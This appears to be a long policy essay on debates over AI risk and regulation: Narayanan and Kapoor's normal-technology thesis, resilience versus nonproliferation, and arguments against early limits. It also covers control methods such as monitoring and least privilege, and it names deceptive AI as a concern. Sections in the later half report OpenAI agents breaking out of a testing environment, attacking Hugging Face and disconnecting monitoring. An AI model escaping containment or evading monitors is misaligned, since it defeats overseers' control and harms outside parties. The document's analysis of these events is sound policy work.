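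Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have reason to be cautious. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

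Organisations also change slowly when nobody's safety is at stake. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around the production line. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures predate today's agents and are a poor guide to present use, but they show how much a count of users can overstate adoption.

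The more an AI system has to learn on the job, the tighter these limits are. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks in real organisations. Cotra asked what would happen if systems became better at transferring skills from fields where data is easy to collect. They would then need much less practice in each workplace, and adoption could speed up.

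The stages also explain some effects of AI better than others. They give good reason to expect AI to replace workers slowly, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and instead base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

AI research is another hard case for the argument that AI will spread slowly, because an AI company can use its own model without persuading a customer or satisfying a regulator. Someone can therefore expect recursive self-improvement and still accept that diffusion will be slow everywhere else. Because AI developers already rely heavily on AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually. They also doubt that more research means more progress. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed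 over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But that finding concerns human researchers competing for one another's attention, and AI systems working inside one company might not have the same problem.

### Intelligence and power

Warnings about superintelligence often place animals, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, with a lot of room above people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, and that the relevant quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They therefore compare an AI system with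 people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent.

This distinction affects where a government should intervene. Growing capability could give an AI system power, and that power could lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping power away from very capable systems, and so concentrate on alignment to make sure the systems use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment as the main defence and would instead concentrate on restricting what systems can access and do.

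To test their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Election forecasts go wrong largely because events are random, and they think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. The persuasion prediction covers only acts against people's own interests, so an AI that won debates or raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute it. Giving up a £20 bonus to charity doesn't count as such an act, because people often donate willingly. A convincing test would need people to do something that seriously harmed them, which few researchers could ethically arrange.

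Comparing an AI system with people who have AI also assumes that the people's AI is on their side. If the most capable system has escaped control, its opponents have only weaker systems or copies of the same one. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Yudkowsky and Soares's definition also avoids part of the objection, because it describes a system that organised groups could not compete with even when using their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor can still doubt that anyone will build such a system, but the idea of one is coherent.

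### Control without outthinking the system

Miotti and Aguirre argue that people can't supervise something much cleverer than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think this frames the problem wrongly. Discussions of control tend to swing between leaving safety decisions to the AI and having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too brittle to leave those decisions to the AI. Having a person approve everything removes much of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving things without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor.

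Most of the methods they favour lie in between and come from older branches of engineering. Auditors can check a system before release and periodically afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI oversee a more capable one. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far and can do so without a better understanding of the market than the traders have.

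Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against relying on a model to refuse harmful requests. A criminal who wants to steal an employee's password might ask one AI system to gather public information about her and another to write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the second system has no information that would show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The defences that work are email filters, browser warnings and staff training, all of which were developed against human attackers. They would also protect against an AI system that had acquired a harmful goal of its own.

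Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to help keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that commercial pressure did not have this effect on social media. People can easily see who is responsible when a car crashes, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause.

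Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the worry that a system might pursue a goal too literally by arguing that organisations give trust in stages. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly would never get a more important job. But a deceptive system would behave well until it had that job. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that advances in AI also improve the detection of deception. This is plausible as long as detection keeps pace with deception, and it depends on the interpretability research that Amodei says needs more time.

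Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is also awkward for them, because observing an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas the surest way to learn how a more capable AI behaves is to build it, which could increase the danger.

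### Why they think AGI is no milestone

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, which claims that no level of capability will have sudden effects. They argue that if AGI were as momentous as people say, everyone should be able to tell when it has arrived. They also say a company's announcement that it had built AGI would be "not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers. The dispute over Astra sixteen months later fits this description quite well, since a government could not have worked out what to do from either side's verdict.

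Another problem with defining AGI by economic value is that the set of valuable tasks changes as machines improve. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value, and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI defined this way will keep receding. A law written to take effect when AI outperforms people at most valuable work might never do so, however much changed in the meantime.

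Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also wants people to stop using the term "AGI", but draws a different lesson. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), she advises people who expect a sudden change to name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research. A government could follow this advice without defining AGI, and the signatories of the AI Safety Connect statement took this approach when they asked for limits on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that "AGI" would make a bad legal trigger, but their case against using any capability as a trigger holds only if they are also right that automating AI research brings no sudden jump.

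### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people or companies can have powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences to build AI, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aguirre's caps on computing power would be a very strict form of nonproliferation.

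Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so governments would have to make the restrictions steadily harsher to keep them effective. Miotti expects the same fall in cost but concludes that a ban is worth having while it works. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a ban would leave the world worse prepared for when it stopped working.

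Their other objection is that relying on a few permitted models makes society fragile. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran the same Microsoft software. If thousands of services depend on the same AI model, a single flaw in it could affect them all. If society's only protection is that nobody else has such a model, a theft or leak removes that protection. Having fewer developers also concentrates economic power and leaves fewer researchers with the access they need to study safety.

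Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its unpredictable dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an intervention is extraordinary if it acts on harm that is only anticipated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a rule has, the stronger the justification it needs. Most limits on capabilities and development have at least the first two, while a ban on using AI for social scoring could have none.

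They estimate that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by no more than that. They recall that the American government once treated encryption software as a controlled export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. They acknowledge that the public has accepted new state powers at other times, as when the FBI expanded its surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

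Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that resilience works comes from cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, and for years they have done this at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Still, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They want governments to help such organizations find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and to pay security experts who report flaws.

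Some critics of AGI-based limits would try to prevent biological attacks by targeting what an attacker must do after getting advice from AI. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that the experts find gaps before attackers do. These measures would also help against attackers who never used AI.

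The policies Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2025 fall into four groups. The first protects society in general, by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, with more technical experts in government, more funding for research on AI risks, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The third consists of specific defences, including early warning systems, a duty to report incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments would not regret policies in these three groups, whatever happens to AI. They admit that the fourth group is riskier. It includes promoting open-weight models, making AI widely available to defenders, and spreading authority among several regulators. If superintelligence did arrive, these policies could make it harder to control,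 so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using them cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor do support strict rules for particular sectors, and they want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. But they object to rules that make sense only to someone who already believes that superintelligence is coming. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. That objection would apply to the 5 per cent figure Bengio uses, and equally to any claim that the probability is negligible.

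Resilience has two weaknesses as a substitute for limits. It helps least with the harm that premise 2 describes, since a society can't recover from something irreversible. Good defences might still make such a disaster less likely, but that is prevention rather than recovery. Resilience is also hard for governments to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all this. A state that can't enforce limits on a handful of companies may also fail to protect every hospital and power station.

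The two approaches can also support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months is worth much more if the government uses it to repair its defences.

### What they accept together with the forecasters of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which appeared in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a future in which companies automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In November 2025, three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, organised the group. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points on which they all agree.

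The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which both sides define as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. This is close to Aguirre's full AGI. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also accept that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

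This is a substantial concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because it makes much of their case depend on a forecast. They think strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, and that nobody will create it in a laboratory by enlarging today's models. The three forecasters think it is more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. When they signed, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so even they did not expect it before 2029.

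Both sides thought AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing tests, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Astra's near-perfect score on one set-up of ARC-AGI-3 came before those dates, but it does little to settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such scores reveal little about real work. The forecasters agree that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

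They agree on more policy than the tone of the original essays suggests. All five say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They say today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build the expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic, so governments should watch for it.

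They disagree about whether external controls will keep working as AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, while the forecasters expect them to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which would leave alignment as the only protection. The statement quotes earlier work in which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a guide to their essay, they also argue that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* examines global risks from both points of view, arguing that governments have to decide while the matter is uncertain.

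### Since the summer of 2026

On 9 July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. In his summary of the talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. On the day of the talk, an OpenAI agent began escaping from its restrictions, and two days later it attacked Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

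In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes how agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. This supports the view that AI still lacks the judgement for independent research, though two cases are a small sample and the agents ran on models older than Astra. As of 3 September, Narayanan and Kapoor's selection of their most important essays in *At a glance* included nothing about the July attack.

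The attack is a particular problem for their argument that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and that organisations would give a system serious responsibilities only after it had proved itself in less critical settings. But Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment, so they did their damage before anyone had adopted them. The Reuters report also mentions earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and monitoring is one of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

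The summer's events support other parts of their argument better. The episode shows why a developer should treat its own models as possibly misaligned, as they and the forecasters had advised eight months earlier. It also shows the value of defences at the places an AI might attack, since Hugging Face could not rely on OpenAI's containment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses similar reasoning. It takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex systems produce in ordinary operation. Normal accidents can still be large, and Perrow thought some technologies should be abandoned because theirs could be catastrophic.

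### AGI as a concept and a priority

Narayanan and Kapoor question what AGI would do, while Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question whether anyone should be aiming for it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they identify six obstacles to choosing good research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They are concerned with what counts as good science, what makes a goal worthwhile, and who gets to decide. When a whole field accepts one distant goal, these questions can seem settled even though few people have discussed them.

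Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals in science, engineering and meeting the needs of society. They suggest that if researchers do need a unifying goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. Specific goals also help lawmakers, because a regulator can judge whether a hospital's diagnostic system works for all its patients but can't judge whether a general intelligence is good.

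But companies are trying to build AGI whether or not the concept is sound. OpenAI's charter commits it to the goal, and investors are funding the attempt. Governments have to deal with the resulting systems even if they never qualify as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address researchers, and giving up AGI as a research goal is compatible with strict limits on the companies that keep pursuing it. Like Aguirre, they want people to stop pursuing AGI, though he is concerned that companies might succeed and they think the pursuit distorts researchers' work.

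Critics concerned with present harms make the more political argument that fear of future machines distracts from surveillance, discrimination and bad working conditions, which the law could restrict today, and gives power to the companies that claim to understand the danger. *AI as Normal Technology* supports part of this argument, listing entrenched discrimination, worse labour conditions, growing inequality and mass surveillance among the serious risks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

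The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, points to time lost in 2023, when leaders of the US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI. Its co-directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, said the closed, industry-dominated meetings had worked as a stalling tactic and used up the momentum for enforceable law. This is good evidence that companies gain from long discussions about AI in general. It doesn't show that AGI was the cause, because companies can stall a privacy law just as well by calling for more meetings about privacy.

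OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack is a closer example of dramatic claims serving a company. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI presented its models as so capable and determined that they had forced their way out, rather than describing the event as negligence or a badly configured test. Its apology was therefore also an advertisement. The difference matters legally because courts already know how to deal with negligence, whereas a machine of unprecedented power seems to call for new laws, which the company will offer to help write. But a negligent company can still have built something dangerous, and blaming OpenAI for poor containment is no reason to expect the next model to be easier to contain.

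The evidence is mixed on whether concern about AGI displaces other laws. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislators introduced 700 bills related to AI in 2024 and passed dozens of them, during a year of loud argument about catastrophe. The number doesn't show how strong those laws were or what legislators might otherwise have passed. Bengio answers that a democracy can discuss several dangers at once. That is true of public debate but less true of a parliament, which has limited time to pass laws.

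The present-harms critics would not necessarily side with Narayanan and Kapoor on every law. Writing in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a reviewer of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay warns against stretching it into a case for deregulation. The reviewer writes that the essay's argument, which is about superintelligence, doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage, because these concern AI that exists now or will exist soon.

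### Sceptics who signed the *Global Call*

Some people who doubt AGI still support red lines. Marcus signed the *Global Call*, as did Crawford, who criticizes AI's present harms, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose history of technology and power Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their essay.

Governments could ban most of the uses on the list even if AI never improved again. In several cases, AI's weakness is a reason for the ban, since no one should connect an unreliable system to a nuclear arsenal. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI must not control nuclear weapons, although they would not describe this limit as preparation for AGI.

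The examples about weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure depend on more capable AI, but not on AGI. A narrow system that was very good at designing pathogens or breaking into power grids would be enough. The lines against self-replication and self-improvement, and the principle that people must always be able to shut a system down, are most closely connected to the fear of losing control. Even a sceptic might accept these as a precaution, since a ban on something AI can't do prevents no useful work. The precaution becomes burdensome if developers have to prove that every system lacks the banned ability, because developers of harmless systems would have to prove it too.

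People can therefore reject premise 1 and still support several of the limits the *Global Call* proposes. A danger that exists today justifies an immediate ban on the use that causes it. But the case for capping computing power or halting superintelligence depends on the premises about AGI that many of these signatories doubt.

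## The case that early limits would do more harm than good

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg opposes policies that would slow the arrival of superintelligence, which he expects people to be using within a few years. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, his doesn't depend on AGI being distant. He counts loss of control among the risks but thinks restricting AI would leave people poorer and less safe.

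Opponents of early limits make four main arguments. Limits would delay large benefits, especially in medicine. Rules written for today's systems would fit later ones poorly and be hard to repeal. Compliance costs would protect the largest developers from competition, and those developers might help write the rules. Finally, any authority strong enough to stop AGI would itself hold dangerous power.

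### What opponents of limits said in 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI. He did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a similar order less than two weeks later (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). In that order, Trump attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

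The order sets a threshold but attaches no duty to it. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

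When Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump refused, partly to stay ahead of China and partly because he doubted the danger. He called the concern "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In two posts carried by Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president and warned against killing "the Golden Goose". Later that month, when the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies, Vice President JD Vance praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

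Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the market and existing law are enough. "We don't need any new laws," he said, reasoning that a company that doubts the safety of its product can hold it back (Business Today, *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*). At a meeting on AI convened by King Charles, he urged lawmakers to regulate products instead of AI itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, though only weeks before he had advised AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

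Huang does accept one severe limit on development. If companies had no way to contain their experiments, he told the journalist Ezra Klein, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). Someone would have to establish that a company could no longer contain its systems. Huang relies on civil and criminal liability to keep companies careful. Liability works well for harm that a company can pay for, but it does less to prevent irreversible harm because courts usually act after the damage.

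Zuckerberg argued similarly in September that each company has its own reasons to slow down when necessary, because users will avoid agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to wait (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026), described his position as close to that of Huang, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

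Companies do sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work over safety concerns in 2026 and resumed it after adding safeguards, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). Scribner also notes that a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. These pauses are evidence that companies will accept a modest delay, but they are a poor guide to what a company would do if stopping gave a rival a decisive advantage.

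### The cost of delay

Zuckerberg's strongest example of a benefit is medicine. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, started a research effort to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects AI to make this possible much sooner. Their organisation, Biohub, has released open models of cells and proteins that help scientists design drugs. He also hopes for personalised treatments for rare conditions, which the industry neglects in favour of common ones. If he is right, a limit that delays such work will harm people, even though nobody can identify them.

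The argument is strongest against caps on computing power and bans on superintelligence, because they would stop general systems before anyone knew what those systems could discover. It gives almost no reason to oppose a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Someone who cites medicine as a reason to reject limits in general is assuming that every limit would do as much harm as the strictest ones.

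Aguirre, who favours the strictest limits, replies that people can have the medical benefits without AGI. Responding to Zuckerberg's essay in Fortune (2026), he called for governments to facilitate a pause on advanced AI and promised scientific breakthroughs from "controllable AI tools". AlphaFold, which is both superhuman and narrow, is evidence for his view, as are Biohub's models. But Zuckerberg hopes for more than better tools, and expects AI to test and refine hypotheses over weeks or months in every field of research. Nobody yet knows how much future medical progress depends on such systems, so Aguirre can't promise that patients would lose nothing under a ban.

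Even so, a month's delay in AI may delay a cure by less than a month. Zuckerberg himself wants the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to streamline how they test and approve treatments, because he expects current procedures to fall behind discovery. Where trials and approvals determine how soon a treatment arrives, a somewhat later model may make little difference to patients. A delay in AI would matter more if governments took his advice and removed that constraint.

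Zuckerberg's own decisions also suggest that delay is sometimes worthwhile. In August he warned that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, but in September he described Meta's delay of several months as clearly right. He can hold both views if he thinks companies know better than governments when to wait, but then he objects to governments making the decision, not to delay itself. He also grants in his essay that when American companies are further ahead, taking more time may lead to safer solutions.

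Estimates of the financial cost of early limits are weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislators enacted 131 in 2025, so it doesn't show what a limit on only the most advanced systems would cost.

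### Rules that go out of date

The American policy analysts Adam Thierer and Dean Ball, among others, argue that rules written for one generation of AI work poorly for the next and are hard to repeal. For example, a fixed cap on computing power would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved.

Zuckerberg applies similar reasoning to safety reviews. Because the field changes so quickly, he prefers close cooperation to "a rigid process and review timeline". Companies would give officials partly trained versions of new models, so that the government could start repairing weaknesses in critical systems before the release. But the government would have no power to stop a release if the repairs were not ready.

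Colorado is a recent test of whether early rules go wrong and whether governments can undo them. The state passed an AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The European Union has also postponed the duties its AI Act places on high-risk systems. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Shrivastava's *Speed to safety*.

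In both places, politicians decided that their first timetable or text was inadequate, which supports the claim that early rules misfire. But neither rule was hard to undo. Colorado replaced its law within two years, under pressure from a large company and the federal government. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a legislature has repaired a bad rule or abandoned a good one that companies disliked. On this evidence, an early limit on AI is at least as likely to be weakened too soon as to outlive its usefulness. Older laws may be harder to change, because officials and companies build their routines around them, and changing a treaty may require many governments to agree.

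A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, addresses the fear that early limits will become permanent. Legislators from both parties in the US House of Representatives proposed a time limit of this kind in June 2026, but in a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was defending the states' freedom to respond to new risks, but his point also applies to a safety rule that backfires, which could do harm for three years before it expired.

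Automatic expiry suits some parts of a law better than others. It is useful for a computing threshold or a list of required tests, which lawmakers will probably want to revise every year or two. But a ban on systems that people can't shut down should not lapse because a legislature is deadlocked on the day it needs renewing. Governments could put the ban in permanent law and set expiry dates only for the technical details. Bengio recommends something close to this when he asks for broad principles that a regulator can adapt.

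### Small firms and the GDPR

Complying with a rule has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and record-keeping. A large company can spread these over many customers, while a new one may be unable to afford them. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, makes this argument about differing state laws, which he says burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from a state. The best-known test of this effect is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

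The preprint *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* found that a third of the apps on the Google Play Store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and attributed both the disappearances and a loss of innovation to the law. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns dispute this explanation in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022). They argue that Google was removing low-quality apps in the same period, and that the preprint may have measured the effect of those removals instead of the law's.

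They compared Google's store with Apple's, which saw no similar drop, although the GDPR covers Europeans' personal data whichever phone they use. Kollnig and Binns add that the EU provided less than 20 per cent of app revenue, which makes it harder to see why developers would abandon an app worldwide over a European law. The GDPR may still have contributed to the drop, but they conclude that separating its effect from Google's removals is nearly impossible without data that only Google has. A third is therefore better read as the size of the whole drop than as an estimate of the law's effect.

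*Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared how apps on Google Play tracked their users in 2017 and 2020. The average app sent data to about the same number of tracking companies in both years, and the tracking market remained about as concentrated. Earlier research on a representative subset of the 2020 apps had found that about 70 per cent sent data to trackers as soon as a user first opened them, and that fewer than 10 per cent asked for the consent that the law requires.

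The tracking market is a natural place for compliance costs to entrench large companies, yet little entrenchment happened there. But this is a weak test, because so many apps ignored the law, and an app that never asks for consent hasn't paid the full cost of compliance. The widespread noncompliance also makes it less likely that these costs drove out a third of all apps, though some careful developers may have left because they expected regulators to enforce the law.

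Neither result applies easily to AGI. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one small app. The limits discussed here mostly concern the few companies that train the largest models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. An app developer who buys access to such a model would have no new duties as a developer under the bill. The GDPR is more relevant to broad laws on how businesses use AI, and to any safety rule that unintentionally covers small developers.

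A narrow scope therefore removes much of the objection about compliance costs. A revenue floor, which exempts companies that earn less than a set amount, would protect small firms even if they used a lot of computing power. But it would also exempt a new company that used investors' money to build a very powerful model before earning anything. A government could instead limit the exemption to paperwork and apply its red lines to everyone. Small firms might still suffer indirectly if a limit kept the best models, which they depend on, off the market.

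### Companies that ask for rules

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Sacks thought new rules would lock in the lead of established companies and hold back newer ones. He told companies frightened by their own models to slow down without waiting for permission, and he suspected they were worried about being sued after a damaging cyberattack. Smaller developers have reason to share some of this suspicion. Ingham reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (2026) that Cohere objected to Anthropic's proposal that AI companies set joint safety standards. Tom's Hardware describes an antitrust lawsuit whose plaintiffs call the companies' plans to slow down "self-serving".

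Trump read the same proposals in nearly the opposite way. He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He took this as a sign of a hoax, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, since people usually give more weight to statements that harm the speaker's own interests. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* acknowledges fears that rules could protect incumbents, but answers that having no rules is hard to justify when developers themselves say the consequences could be extraordinary.

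Sacks and Trump could each be right about different rules, since expensive audits for every developer would help the largest companies, while a ban on the most advanced models would hurt the companies closest to building them. Amodei's proposal, as Shrivastava describes it, would treat frontier models like aircraft, requiring technical tests and audits and blocking or reversing the release of any model that fails. As long as only the leading companies build such models, the burden would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The tests could later become a barrier to a challenger that reached the frontier, because the incumbents would have helped to design them.

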